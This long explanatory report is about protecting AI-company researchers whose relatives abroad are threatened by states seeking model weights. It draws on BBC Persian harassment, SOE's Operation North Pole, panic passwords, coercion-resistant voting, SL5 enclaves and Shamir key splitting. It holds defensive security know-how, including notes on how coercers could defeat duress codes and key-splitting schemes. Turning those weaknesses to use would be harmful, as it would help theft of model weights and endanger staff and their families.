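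The BBC surveyed 102 BBC Persian staff in March 2020. According to BBC News' *BBC appeals to UN over Iran's harassment of Persian service staff*, 71 of them had experienced harassment, a third said that the authorities had harassed or questioned one or both of their parents, and over half felt under pressure to leave their jobs. Peachey reports that at least 44 staff said in a survey that relatives had lost jobs or businesses. Surveys of current staff may understate the pressure because they miss anyone who has already given in and quit. They may also overstate it if people with the worst experiences were the keenest to answer.

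In a case very close to Mira's, Iran had arrested a BBC reporter's 27-year-old sister, and someone contacted the reporter over Skype, threatened her life and offered to free the sister if she quit or spied on her colleagues. BBC News doesn't mention how she responded. Iran has denied harassing BBC staff, and no court has examined this story, but it is a rare public account of someone using a detained relative to try to recruit an employee as a spy.

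By 2025, Iran was also targeting people with weaker ties to the service. Doughty Street Chambers' *BBC World Service files urgent appeal to UN over alarming escalation*, a statement from the barristers who represent the BBC, describes harassment of former employees and of the families of partners and freelancers. Officials stopped relatives returning from holidays, pressed them for information about the journalist and asked them to call the journalist and say to stop working for the BBC. An AI company that offered help only to current employees with threatened parents would miss many people in these positions. It should also cover contractors, recent leavers and partners' relatives. Mira's colleague from Ohio might need help too, if he has married someone whose family lives abroad.

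### The appeals to the United Nations

The BBC has complained repeatedly to UN human rights experts since 2017, with support from journalists' unions. The experts can question a government and criticize it publicly, but can't order it to do anything. In October 2017 they called on Iran to end all legal action against the staff and their families, and in March 2020 they condemned the harassment again.

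Iran kept the asset freeze in place. In February 2022 the BBC filed a new complaint that harassment of relatives and financial pressure had both increased, according to BBC News' *BBC accuses Iran of escalating harassment of Persian journalists*. Two years later a UN fact-finding mission confirmed that Iran had summoned, threatened and sometimes arrested journalists' relatives. Around the same time, the BBC learned from leaked documents that Iranian courts had reportedly convicted some of its journalists in secret, according to *UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reports on the threats faced* (2024) by AIB, an association of international broadcasters.

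The BBC appealed again in June 2025, and the experts wrote to Iran. Iran replied in September, accusing BBC Persian of "media warfare". Doughty Street Chambers' *BBC World Service urges the UN to condemn Iran’s allegations* (2025) notes that this was the first time Iran's government had officially admitted taking legal action against the staff. The admission could help journalists prove to a foreign court or immigration officer that they are in danger, but it did not help their relatives.

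Eight years of appeals therefore produced a good official record but did not visibly reduce the harassment. Iran might have treated the families even worse without the appeals, but nobody can check that. An AI company should be ready to make such an appeal for a detained relative, without telling the employee that it is likely to get anyone released.

### Radio Free Asia and Iran International

Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, had similar trouble with China. Its Uyghur reporters in Washington covered the repression of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in the Xinjiang region. By the end of 2014, Chinese authorities were holding three brothers of the reporter Shohret Hoshur. In 2018 his colleague Gulchehra Hoja told a congressional commission that more than twenty of her relatives had disappeared, probably into detention camps. Both reporters were American citizens,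 but their citizenship didn't protect their families, and it wouldn't protect Mira's.

Radio Free Asia also shows that an employer's help can end suddenly. After the Trump administration cut off its funding in 2025, the broadcaster laid off most of its staff. An AI start-up can run out of money too, so if it promises to pay for two years of legal help, it should set the money aside when it makes the promise.

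Iran International, a Persian-language television channel in London, had to protect its journalists from attack as well as their relatives from arrest. It moved its broadcasting to Washington in 2023 after British security officials warned staff of serious threats to their lives, according to Freedom House's *TNR Watch July 17, 2025* (2025). Iran International's *BBC accuses Iran of escalating intimidation of Persian service journalists* goes further, reporting that MI5 said it could no longer protect the team. The channel later returned, and in March 2024 attackers stabbed its presenter Pouria Zeraati outside his London home.

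The move gave the staff some distance from people who wanted to attack them in London, but their parents were still in Iran. Moving Mira from San Francisco to another office would not help her parents either. A company should offer relocation when the employee is in danger, but shouldn't expect it to end a threat against someone else.

### What an AI company could offer

The BBC's public statements mostly cover its appeals, its lobbying and police protection for some staff. They give little detail about leave, pay or other help for individuals, so the package below is a proposal rather than a copy of a tested scheme.

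Suppose Mira calls the company an hour after her mother repeats the officers' question to her. That same day, the company should give her the number of a lawyer who represents her, not the company. It could retain two or three outside firms in advance, agree to pay for a fixed number of hours, and give up any right to see what she discusses with the lawyer. At least one firm should know both criminal and immigration law.

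A security specialist should then work out with her what the officers asked, what they already knew, whether she is in danger herself and which of her phones or accounts they might be watching. She and the specialist also need to decide what she will say next Sunday. If she stops calling, the officers may guess that she has reported them, and her parents will be frightened. Cutting off relatives may not protect them. The Hong Kong activist Simon Cheng, who has asylum in Britain, publicly broke with his family for their safety, but police still questioned his parents and sisters, according to ICIJ's *Parliamentary committee labels China flagrant perpetrator of transnational repression on UK soil* (2025).

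Mira should be able to take paid leave from that day, but nobody should force her to. Some people will want to stay at work, and an unexplained absence could attract attention. If she takes leave, her team needs to know only that she is away.

In the first month, the company and Mira can agree on changes to her work. She might move temporarily to a project that doesn't use unreleased models, with the same salary, title and bonus. Her shares should keep vesting, since they can be worth more than her salary and some companies stop vesting during long leave. Her manager should not mark her down for a slow quarter.

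An employee whose relatives are threatened will probably need counseling. A researcher who interviewed nearly 100 targets of transnational repression told Canada's House of Commons that all of them reported great distress and most had little or no support. The most important factor in how they responded was whether they had family in the country responsible. Activists without immediate family there were typically more likely to continue their activism.

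Money can weaken some threats. If officials stop a researcher's parents' pensions, worth perhaps $400 a month, the company could replace them for $4,800 a year. It could also lend her the value of an apartment that a court won't let her inherit. Money can't do much if officials imprison a relative or confiscate a passport. Sanctions may restrict payments to some countries, so a lawyer should check before anyone sends money. The payments should also be private, because an official who hears that a rich American company is covering the losses has a reason to take more.

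**The first year.** Threats of this kind can last much longer than a month's leave. AIB reports that in a later BBC survey, nearly 70 percent of respondents said they had been unable to say goodbye to one or both parents before they died in Iran. A company can't arrange a safe visit home, but it can pay for Mira to meet her parents in a third country and have someone assess the risk first. The choice of country matters. In 2019, Iran's agents lured the Paris-based opposition journalist Ruhollah Zam to Baghdad, kidnapped him and took him to Iran, which executed him the following year.

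The company should review the arrangements with her every few months and let her return to her old work when the danger has passed. If she leaves for another job, the help should continue for a fixed period, because she will still remember what the coercer wants to know. Ending it on her last day would also make it hard for her to resign, and resigning might be the safest choice for her family.

### Visas for the researcher and the relatives

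Mira is a US citizen, so she doesn't need a visa. A colleague on a work visa, who already has reason to keep quiet about a threat, might apply for asylum in the United States, Britain or Canada. But refugee law generally requires applicants to fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. An officer who wants trade secrets may not be acting for any of these reasons. The colleague's lawyer could argue that his government would treat his refusal to cooperate as political disloyalty, but this argument might fail.

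If he won asylum in the United States, he could bring his spouse and unmarried children under 21, but not his parents. Ordinary work visas in all three countries usually don't cover parents either. Some other routes exist, but most are open to very few people.

| Route | Whom it might help | How many it admits |
|---|---|---|
| US: citizen sponsors a parent | Mira's parents | No annual limit, but processing often takes over a year |
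| US: S visa for informants | Someone who gives authorities critical information about organized crime or terrorism, and close family | At most 250 informants a year |
| US: residence on intelligence grounds | Someone the CIA director and other officials want to admit, and immediate family | At most 100 people a year, including family |
| UK: adult dependent relative | A parent who needs long-term daily care unavailable at home | Over 2,000 a year before Britain tightened the rules in 2012, and a small fraction of that in the years after |
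| Canada: parents and grandparents program | Parents of citizens and permanent residents | Up to 10,000 applications in 2025, all from sponsors who registered in 2020 |
| Canada: human rights defenders | Defenders who have already fled their country, and their families | 250 places a year from 2021, later doubled |

The first row is by far the most useful to Mira. A company could offer every employee, whatever their nationality, free legal help with sponsoring relatives from the day they join. If Mira applied years before a threat, her application wouldn't suggest that she had reported one. Legal help would not work for everyone. In June 2025, for example, the United States barred most Iranian citizens from entering, although it initially made an exception for the parents of US citizens.

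None of these routes helps a relative who can't leave. Iran has confiscated relatives' passports and banned some from traveling, and a visa is no use to someone border guards will turn back. Refugee status generally requires a person to be outside their own country. Applying at a foreign embassy can itself be dangerous if officials notice the visit. Lancaster University's *Tackling Transnational Repression* recommends helping families get humanitarian visas and temporary travel documents. The documents could help someone whose government refuses to renew a passport, but only once that person is abroad.

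Helping some relatives leave may only shift the pressure to those who stay. If Mira's parents moved to San Francisco without her brother, the officers could visit him next. Her parents may also be too old or too attached to their town to go. The company should ask Mira what her relatives want, preferably before it spends months on an application.

### Official help in 2026

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on transnational repression in Britain in July 2025. According to Hansard's *Transnational Repression in the UK (JCHR Report)* (2026), it found no significant gaps in the criminal law but wanted better enforcement. It also asked for an official definition of the problem, systematic data, better police training and a national hotline. Red Notice Monitor's *The Protection Gap* reports that the committee wanted the hotline within 12 months, staffed by people trained to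 recognize this kind of repression. Victims were staying silent because they feared for relatives abroad, distrusted the authorities or didn't recognize what was happening to them, and many witnesses had given up trying to report threats.

The government replied in October 2025. The Tackling Transnational Repression in the UK Working Group (2025), a coalition of civil society groups, told the home secretary that it was "dismayed" by the reply and said it lacked an appropriate definition and a clear plan for working with communities. The group also argued that the standard police numbers, 999 for emergencies and 101 for everything else, do not meet victims' needs. Jarvis (2025) had defended this arrangement as security minister in *Transnational Repression Review* in May 2025, after a government review.

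Ministers have since improved the advice. Hanson (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament in May 2026 that the government had updated its public guidance and that the National Protective Security Authority had published its own. The government's guidance, *What to do if you think you are the victim*, still directs people to 999 or 101. It advises them to report early, without waiting to collect evidence, and to keep a dated log of incidents if they can do so safely. Mira could use that advice, but the examples in the guidance, which include stalking, online harassment and assassination, don't cover police questioning someone's parents abroad. If she worked in London and called 101, she might well have to explain to the call handler how such questioning can be used to coerce her.

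Mira might also fall outside some definitions of transnational repression. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026) notes that the UN human rights office defines it as an attempt to deter, silence or punish dissent, criticism or human rights advocacy. Mira has never criticized her old government, and the officers are trying to get research from her rather than silence her. The US Justice Department's description is broader and includes coercing individuals. The British guidance covers people whom states see as a threat or "otherwise wish to control", which could include her. Governments should state plainly that a threat to relatives counts even when its purpose is to get trade secrets.

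Since 2022, the FBI has had a web page explaining how to report transnational repression. The US government has also imposed sanctions and visa restrictions on some foreign officials. These measures punish the people responsible and may deter others, but they do not provide a lawyer or a safe place for a victim's parents. The Congressional Research Service reports that the government ended some foreign aid projects on transnational repression after a review that began in January 2025. In July 2026, a bill to authorize training for federal, state and local officials was still pending in Congress.

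Canada leaves criminal investigations mainly to its national police, the RCMP, according to the G7 members' list of their measures (2025). Like the FBI, the RCMP can do little for an employee's parents in another country, so an AI company should treat help from the authorities as an addition to its own.

### Publicity or quiet diplomacy

BBC Persian's journalists have often responded to threats by publicizing them. The reporter Kasra Naji said that around Christmas 2020, Iranian intelligence officers questioned relatives of six colleagues and told them to pass on death threats. He thought speaking out was "the only way to safeguard us". A government that wants good relations abroad may hesitate to harm a family whose names journalists and diplomats know.

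Iran may also punish journalists and their relatives when journalists go public. UN experts said that Iran had targeted several journalists for going public and seeking UN protection, according to UN News' *Iran* (2020). ISHR's *BBC Persian staff, former staff and contributors*, a record kept by a human rights organization, includes alleged threats against relatives in response to what journalists told the UN Human Rights Council. Part of the risk of going public therefore falls on relatives still in Iran, who never agreed to it.

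Quiet diplomacy lets the other government back down without embarrassment. An American diplomat could ask about Mira's parents in a private meeting, perhaps along with other cases. But the parents are not US citizens, so the United States has no right to visit them in jail, and diplomats would have to weigh her case against trade and everything else the two governments discuss. A private request is also easy to ignore. The parliamentary committee warned that leaving transnational repression out of diplomacy could embolden the states responsible.

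Hoshur's case offers some hope, because China released two of his three brothers at the end of 2015, after American officials had raised the matter and newspapers had covered it. It is hard to tell which of these, if either, led to the release. Three years later, the much larger number of detentions in Hoja's family suggested that neither gave Uyghur reporters' relatives lasting protection.

Publicity suits Mira less than it suits a television presenter. Iran already knows where BBC journalists work and that they have refused to quit. Mira's coercer may not know that she has told anyone, and that ignorance protects her. A newspaper article would end that protection, and other governments would learn from it that she is worth threatening, so her company should start quietly. If the authorities detain her parents, or if the coercer already knows that she has refused, she has less to lose from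 publicity and may reasonably want to try it.

She and, as far as possible, her parents should make the decision. They can't discuss it freely on a monitored phone, so she should ask them when they next meet abroad, before there is an emergency. The company should not issue a statement to protect its own reputation, nor should it stop her from speaking because it fears losing business in that country.

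## Wartime radio security checks and modern duress codes

A duress signal lets someone ask for help while a coercer is watching. Modern versions are usually passwords, but the most instructive failure involved radio operators in the Second World War.

The Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British wartime organization, sent agents into occupied Europe to support resistance groups. Each radio operator agreed with London on security checks, deliberate errors to include in every genuine message. An operator whom the Germans caught and forced to transmit could warn London by leaving the checks out.

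The Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch SOE radio operator, on March 6, 1942. He sent the messages they wanted but left out his security checks, confident that London would notice. Instead, SOE told him to expect another agent, who arrived on March 27 and was captured, according to The Independent. Lauwers also put "CAU" at the beginning of his messages and "GHT" at the end, but London missed that too. SOE told another operator by radio, "You ought to use your security checks," which alerted the Germans to the checks' existence.

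The deception lasted 20 months, and the Germans received almost 200 parachute drops, according to Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of a memoir by Hermann Giskes, the German officer who ran the operation. In January 1953 an MP said the Germans had captured 54 agents and executed 47 of them at the Mauthausen concentration camp. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden called these figures "substantially correct", according to the UK Parliament's record *British Secret Service (Mr. H. M. G. Lauwers)*. Some later accounts put the number of dead at 50.

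The MP blamed Lauwers for the losses, saying he had deceived London. A coerced person whose warning goes unnoticed can later look like a willing helper. An AI company should therefore keep a dated log of every duress signal. The log could also help someone like Mira argue in court that she acted under duress.

### Why London did not act

SOE had other reasons to be suspicious. Leo Marks, its head of codes, later said he had noticed that the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, unlike those from operators working under pressure in other countries. He sent one operator a deliberately garbled message that he thought only a professional codebreaker could read, and got an answer. His superior told him not to discuss it. Marks set out his suspicions in a report in January 1943, but SOE took months to act.

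A missing security check could work as a warning. When the Germans forced a captured agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, to transmit, he left out his check and MI6 broke off contact, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*. SOE's Dutch section did not take missing checks seriously. It believed it was building a successful network, and heeding them would have meant admitting that the Germans had caught its agents.

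At an AI company, a duress signal should go to a security officer who is on duty at all hours and can stop a file transfer without anyone's permission. It should not go to a project leader who is waiting for the work it would interrupt. The officer should not text the researcher who sent it to ask whether she meant it, because the coercer may be holding her phone.

A missing check is also ambiguous, since a tired operator can forget it. A duress code is clearer because the person has to enter it, although people can do so by mistake.

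### Panic passwords

A panic password appears to work like a normal one but secretly signals that someone is forcing the user to log in. In *Panic Passwords*, Clark and Hengartner (2008) assume that the coercer knows about panic passwords and how the system works, can see what the user types, and can make her log in repeatedly. Even then, he must be unable to tell a panic password from the real one.

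The simplest system has one real password and one panic password. If an intruder forces an employee to let him into her office, she enters the panic code, and the door opens as usual while a silent alarm goes to the police. Making her enter the other code afterwards won't help him, because the alarm has already gone out. He could make her write down both codes and choose one himself, which would give him a 50 percent chance of avoiding the alarm. If she had three panic codes, his chance would fall to 25 percent.

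This system works badly if the coercer needs only one genuine login. Suppose Mira's panic password silently blocks any copying of model weights. The coercer can make her log in twice with different passwords, and one of them must be real. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever someone uses two different valid passwords within a set time. The order of the passwords doesn't matter, so the lock doesn't show him which is real. But if he knows Mira logged in normally an hour ago, he can conclude that a password that triggers the lock is a panic password.

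A coercer who can return next week can wait until the lock ends. For this case, Clark and Hengartner proposed a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words act as a panic password, and anything else produces an error message. Mira could then invent a new panic password every time the coercer demanded her password. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows 25,000^5 combinations, or about 73 bits, far too many to guess. They expected many typing mistakes to produce a non-word, and so an error message rather than a false alarm, but they hadn't tested this.

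The coercer could get around all of these systems by forcing Mira to reset her password. Clark and Hengartner therefore recommend that, in serious cases, people set and reset passwords only in a controlled place where nobody can coerce them. An AI company could require staff to do this at its security office. It should give panic passwords to everyone in the same role, not only to staff with relatives abroad.

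### Fake voting credentials

People who vote online face a similar problem because a relative or employer can watch them do it. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2002), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, call a voting system coercion-resistant if a coercer can't feasibly determine whether a voter obeyed a demand to vote a certain way, abstain or hand over her secret keys.

In their system, the voter receives a secret credential and can make fake ones that look the same. She can give the coercer a fake or vote with it in front of him. The system accepts any vote cast with a fake but later leaves it out of the count, without revealing which votes it removed. She needs at least one private moment to cast her real vote and another to obtain the real credential. Some newer designs provide the second by having voters collect real and fake credentials in a privacy booth.

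Hiding the difference is harder than it looks. Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024), in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, found a weakness in this design and in later systems built on it. The step that removes votes before the count reveals more than it needs to, which could put coerced voters at risk. They proposed a corrected version. AI companies could face a similar problem if a panic password seems to work normally on the login screen but is exposed by an activity report that the coercer makes Mira open.

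Fake credentials would work poorly against theft of model weights, because whoever receives a model can run it and see whether it works, whereas a coercer can't pick out one voter's ballot from the total. They would work better against sabotage. If a coercer orders Mira to alter training data, she could submit the change with a fake credential, and the system would show it as accepted but keep it out of the real training data. Sabotage is slow to show results, so the coercer would have little reason to suspect her. A second insider could still check for him whether the change was real, unless the system showed it as accepted to everyone outside the security team.

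### Passwords that people cannot recite

A different approach is to give people a password they don't consciously know. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) did this with a computer game similar to Guitar Hero. Circles fall down six columns, and the player presses the matching key as each one reaches the bottom. Most of the circles follow a hidden sequence of 30 keys, which repeats throughout 30 to 45 minutes of training. The player gets better at the sequence without being able to say what it is, much as people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

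There are over 240 billion possible sequences, equivalent to about 38 bits. To log in, the user plays for five or six minutes while the game mixes her sequence with two others. The game lets her in if she does reliably better on her own sequence than on the others.

In the first experiment, 35 people hit 79.2 percent of the circles in their trained sequence and 70.6 percent in the others. The difference is clear for the group, but a login system has to recognize individuals.

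| Time since training | Length of test | People whose training showed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| One week | Standard | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Two weeks | Double | 49 of 80 (61%) |

The participants didn't seem able to give the password away. They rated their own sequence only slightly more familiar than ones they hadn't learned, at 6.5 against 5.15 on a ten-point scale. Bojinov and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the sequence by having people play every possible three-key fragment. The 34 participants in that test scored 73.9 percent on fragments from their own sequence and 73.2 percent on the rest, a difference too small to help an attacker.

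Schneier (2012), in *Implicit Passwords*, liked the direction of the research but thought the system unrealistic, because people would not spend 45 minutes learning a password. That objection is fair for an email account, but the few people with access to model weights could reasonably spend 45 minutes. However, a login that failed to recognize more than half of them after a week would be useless. Bojinov and colleagues expected longer training and better tests to improve reliability.

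The system stops a coercer from learning Mira's password and entering a guarded building in her place, but it doesn't stop him from forcing her to go to work as usual and copy the file herself. Bojinov and colleagues note that it needs a guard at the door, because a coercer could otherwise make her log in remotely and then take over the session.

### Emergency PINs at cash machines

For years, people spread a rumor that entering a PIN backwards at a cash machine would summon the police. The American inventor Joseph Zingher patented such a system in 1998 but never sold it, and Kansas banks turned down a free trial. In 2009 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study the idea. FTC staff found in the *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN, so they had no data on whether one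 would reduce crime.

The staff noted that a frightened customer might struggle to reverse a PIN, which could be up to 12 digits long at Bank of America, and that a robber who noticed the delay might hurt her. Only about a quarter of police responses to reported robberies came within five minutes. Robbers could also adapt by waiting until the customer had taken out the money. The staff concluded that the benefits might not justify the costs, but that the evidence was too weak for a firm answer.

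The closest thing to a field test of duress codes was a trial of visible alarm buttons. In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo installed them on several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. The buttons produced 500 alarms in less than six months, none of them genuine, and the police asked the bank to remove them. In a Pennsylvania borough, most people who pressed a similar button thought it would call customer service.

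An AI company would still have to deal with false alarms, but it has some advantages over a bank. It can train every user in person, and its systems can stop a transfer without waiting for the police. It also has more time, since a cash machine pays out in seconds, while terabytes of model weights can take a day or more to send over the internet. Copying two terabytes to a portable drive at a gigabyte per second would take about half an hour.

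### A false-alarm calculation

Clark and Hengartner give the example of a panic code that swaps the last two digits of the normal one. The *Alarm Tip Sheet* from Hamilton Police in Canada advises against this for burglar alarms, because users often mix up the digits and send a silent alarm without knowing it. It recommends a separate code for the few users who need one.

Suppose 200 employees at an AI company each log in twice a day, 250 days a year, making 100,000 logins a year. They enter a swapped-digit duress code by mistake once in 10,000 logins, and a separate duress code once in 100,000. Once every five years, someone forces an employee to log in, and employees use the duress code in half of these cases. The company would receive a genuine signal about once every ten years.

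The company could also accept the code only with a request to copy weights, which people make 1,000 times a year. If the coercer always wants the weights, this doesn't change the number of genuine signals.

| Where the code works | Type of code | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every login | Swapped digits | 10 | 1% |
| Every login | Separate code | 1 | 9% |
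| Requests to copy weights | Swapped digits | 0.1 | 50% |
| Requests to copy weights | Separate code | 0.01 | 91% |

These rates are invented, but they show how much the design matters. With the worst version, a security officer would handle about 100 false alarms for every genuine one and would soon assume that each was a mistake, much as SOE's Dutch section dismissed the missing checks. With the best version, the officer would receive an alarm only about once every nine years, so the company would have to run drills to make sure the officer knew what to do and employees remembered their codes.

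### What the system should do

A response to a duress code should do little harm if the alarm is false and reveal nothing to the coercer if it is real. A routine delay meets both conditions. If every request to copy weights takes 24 hours, Mira can enter the panic password, show the coercer the usual "request received" message and give the security team a day to act. If only panic requests were slow, the coercer would soon work out why. Requiring a second person's approval could also disguise the delay, since colleagues are often slow to answer.

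A silent alarm should show the officer where the login came from and what the person was trying to do. If Mira sets it off at home at 3 a.m., he may need to call the police, since someone could be in the room with her. They need to know that she may be a hostage and that the alarm may be a mistake, because armed police who arrive expecting a criminal could hurt her.

The system could also show the coercer false information. Clark and Hengartner found no general way to make this work, because the coercer can make the user log in with different passwords and compare the results, so the system would need an endless supply of convincing fakes. A company might be able to produce enough fake customer lists, but a fake frontier model would have to perform like a real one.

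The most drastic option is to destroy the data. *pam_panic*, a Linux login tool by Bandie, erases the keys to an encrypted disk when the user enters a panic password. It could protect research notes on a laptop if the company had a copy elsewhere. But the coercer would soon find that the disk no longer opened, and might punish the person who typed the password. A company shouldn't make its employees take that risk to protect files it could have kept off their laptops.

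### Why relatives are a harder case

Duress codes work best when the coercer is physically present and has little time. Once help arrives or he has to leave, his power over the victim mostly ends. A threat to Mira's parents doesn't end this way. Her company could stop the transfer within minutes of receiving her signal, but no help would reach her parents' town.

She also has less need for a secret code. The officers who visited her parents can't see her desk in San Francisco, so on most days she could walk over to the security team or call a lawyer from a colleague's phone. Usually she stays silent because she fears what will happen after she speaks, and a panic password doesn't remove that fear. Using one might put her parents in more danger if the coercer found out.

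A code would be much more useful during a visit home. If officers took her into a room and told her to log in to her work account, she would be in nearly the same position as the employee with an intruder at the office door. The company could also agree with everyone who travels on a harmless phrase to use when they call in, such as a question about a dentist's appointment. But the officers might keep her for days, so the response would have to stay convincing for longer than one login.

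If the pressure lasts for months, the coercer will eventually ask why he has received nothing useful. Mira could blame a broken system once or twice. After that, the company would have to invent a continuing story, as the Germans did when they reported imaginary sabotage to London and staged a mishap whenever SOE asked an agent to come home. The FBI might want to try a similar deception to identify the coercer. Mira should have her own lawyer and the right to refuse before it starts, because her parents would suffer if the coercer discovered it.

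## Two-person control of model weights

A duress signal helps only if Mira dares to send it. Two-person control can protect the weights even if she tells nobody, because she can't copy them without a colleague's help. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) works out what such control would take against operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

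Version 0.1 of the draft came out in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. A nonprofit task force wrote it with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029.

### Five levels of security

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level adds to the ones below it.

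| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people approve each full copy, and at most 20 people can make one |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Network output capped at around 5 percent of the weights' size a year |
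| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone |

Level 3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Mira may have no more access than one of them, but a state can coach her, wait for months and also threaten her colleagues. A company that worries about coercion by a state therefore needs more than level 3.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 would keep everyone out, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that no company could reach level 5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national effort to reach that level. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current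 best practice at AI companies still falls short of level 5, and companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

### Working with an enclave

Under the 2026 draft, a company keeps the weights of its most sensitive models in weight enclaves, isolated groups of computers that run as little software as possible. Each enclave sits in one building and has no direct network link to any other enclave. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the internet.

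Suppose Mira wants to study how a model arrives at an answer. She writes her analysis code on the research network and submits it for testing. If it passes, the company signs it cryptographically, the enclave runs it, and Mira gets the results. She can't open a programming session inside the enclave and look around. The AI chips themselves must run only code that has a valid signature.

The signature protects the weights only if the review catches harmful programs. RAND gives the example of a program that reads a single weight. It looks harmless, but Mira could run it repeatedly until she had them all. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that someone could leak data by combining operations that are individually safe. They suggest having the chip check the order of operations, or approving operations in bundles. They found that commercial chips did not yet meet their requirements. Nvidia's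 Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and Nvidia's security design does not cover physical attacks.

The enclaves are for training and internal use. A company could not serve customers from a network with no outside connections, so any model it sells needs copies elsewhere. RAND proposed running those copies on sealed devices that cannot output the weights, though it knew of no such device in 2024. Without such devices, a coercer who learned about the enclaves would ask Mira about the copies that serve customers.

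### The second person

Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels. The highest, SenL-5, is for custodians of the weights. Each company decides which actions need dual authorization, but at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a custodian. If someone threatens a researcher's parents to make her request a copy, a custodian still has to agree, and a custodian who is threatened still needs a second person's approval.

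The draft builds on a US government catalog of security controls, which suggests rotating approvers to make collusion less likely. Rotation also makes it harder for a coercer to know whom to threaten next, but it requires more custodians, each of whom is a potential target.

Any computer with access to the protected network, even in a branch office, must be in a secure room, which the draft calls a Red Zone. People enter through two interlocking doors that let in one person at a time. They can't bring in phones or other wireless devices. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, so a colleague could notice if Mira plugged in a drive or photographed a screen.

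Custodians may enter without an escort, but everyone else, including staff at the second-highest level, needs a custodian beside them the whole time. If Mira is an ordinary researcher, her company would have to make her a custodian, which increases the number of people who can approve copies, or assign a custodian to watch her work, which takes up that person's day. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how many custodians a company would need.

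### Splitting a key among five custodians

Someone can change the software that runs an approval system. A stronger method is to encrypt the weights and split the key so that no single person has it. The draft allows companies to use either method and does not specify how many people should share a key.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way of splitting a key in 1979. To let any three of five custodians rebuild a key, the company treats the key as a number *s* and picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*. These define a curve:

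f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The first custodian receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). The company then destroys its copies of *s*, *a* and *b*. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work out *s*, the curve's value at zero.

Suppose the key is 42, *a* is 17 and *b* is 5, and all sums keep only the remainder after division by 97. The custodians receive 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58. The first three can rebuild the key with the formula

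s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 288 + 41 = −55,

and adding 97 gives 42. If only the first two cooperate, they learn that the key is 1 plus the third custodian's number. That number could be anything from 0 to 96, and so could the key. Two custodians together therefore know no more about it than a stranger does. A real key is far too long to guess, but the arithmetic works the same way.

Now suppose that a state has a 10 percent chance of coercing each custodian without anyone noticing, and that these chances are independent. If each of the five had full access, the state would need only one of them, and its chance of success would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If it needs at least three, its chance is

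10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 percent.

Requiring all five custodians would reduce this to 0.001 percent, but the company might lock itself out. If each custodian is unreachable 5 percent of the time, the company would fail to gather all five on about 23 percent of its attempts, compared with about 0.1 percent if it needed only three. Losing shares permanently would be worse, because RAND's level 5 forbids any backup way to recover a lost key.

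The state could also collect shares slowly, one in March and two more in September. The company can prevent this by issuing new shares of the same key every few months. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a state that had collected only one or two before the change would have to start again.

### When custodians fall together

The 0.9 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that custodians are coerced independently of each other, which fails if one government can reach several custodians' parents. A coerced custodian could also tell the coercer who the others are.

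The table shows three ways the custodians' chances of giving in to coercion could be linked. Each custodian's chance is 10 percent in every row.

| How coercion happens | At least one of five falls | At least three of five fall |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| 50% chance of a campaign, in which each falls with probability 20% | 34% | 2.9% |
| 20% chance of a campaign, in which each falls with probability 50% | 19% | 10% |
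| 10% chance that all five fall together | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, splitting the key does nothing to stop theft. In the row above it, the state is more than eleven times as likely to get the key as it would be with independent custodians. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company should care as much about what its custodians have in common as about how reliable each one is.

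A company could keep the custodians' names secret, place them in different offices and choose them from different teams. It could also allow no more than two custodians to have close relatives living under the same government. A state could then pressure only two of them through their families, though it might still pressure others in another way, such as over a debt or an affair. The rule would treat people differently because of where their relatives live, but nobody would lose a job over it, and Mira could still be a custodian. It would be fairest if it covered relatives in every country, including the United States.

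### How long a copy takes through a narrow connection

The enclaves' last defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. This works because the weights are much larger than anything researchers normally need to take out. Sending a terabyte through a connection limited to one megabit per second takes about 93 days. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words every second, more than enough for Mira's written results.

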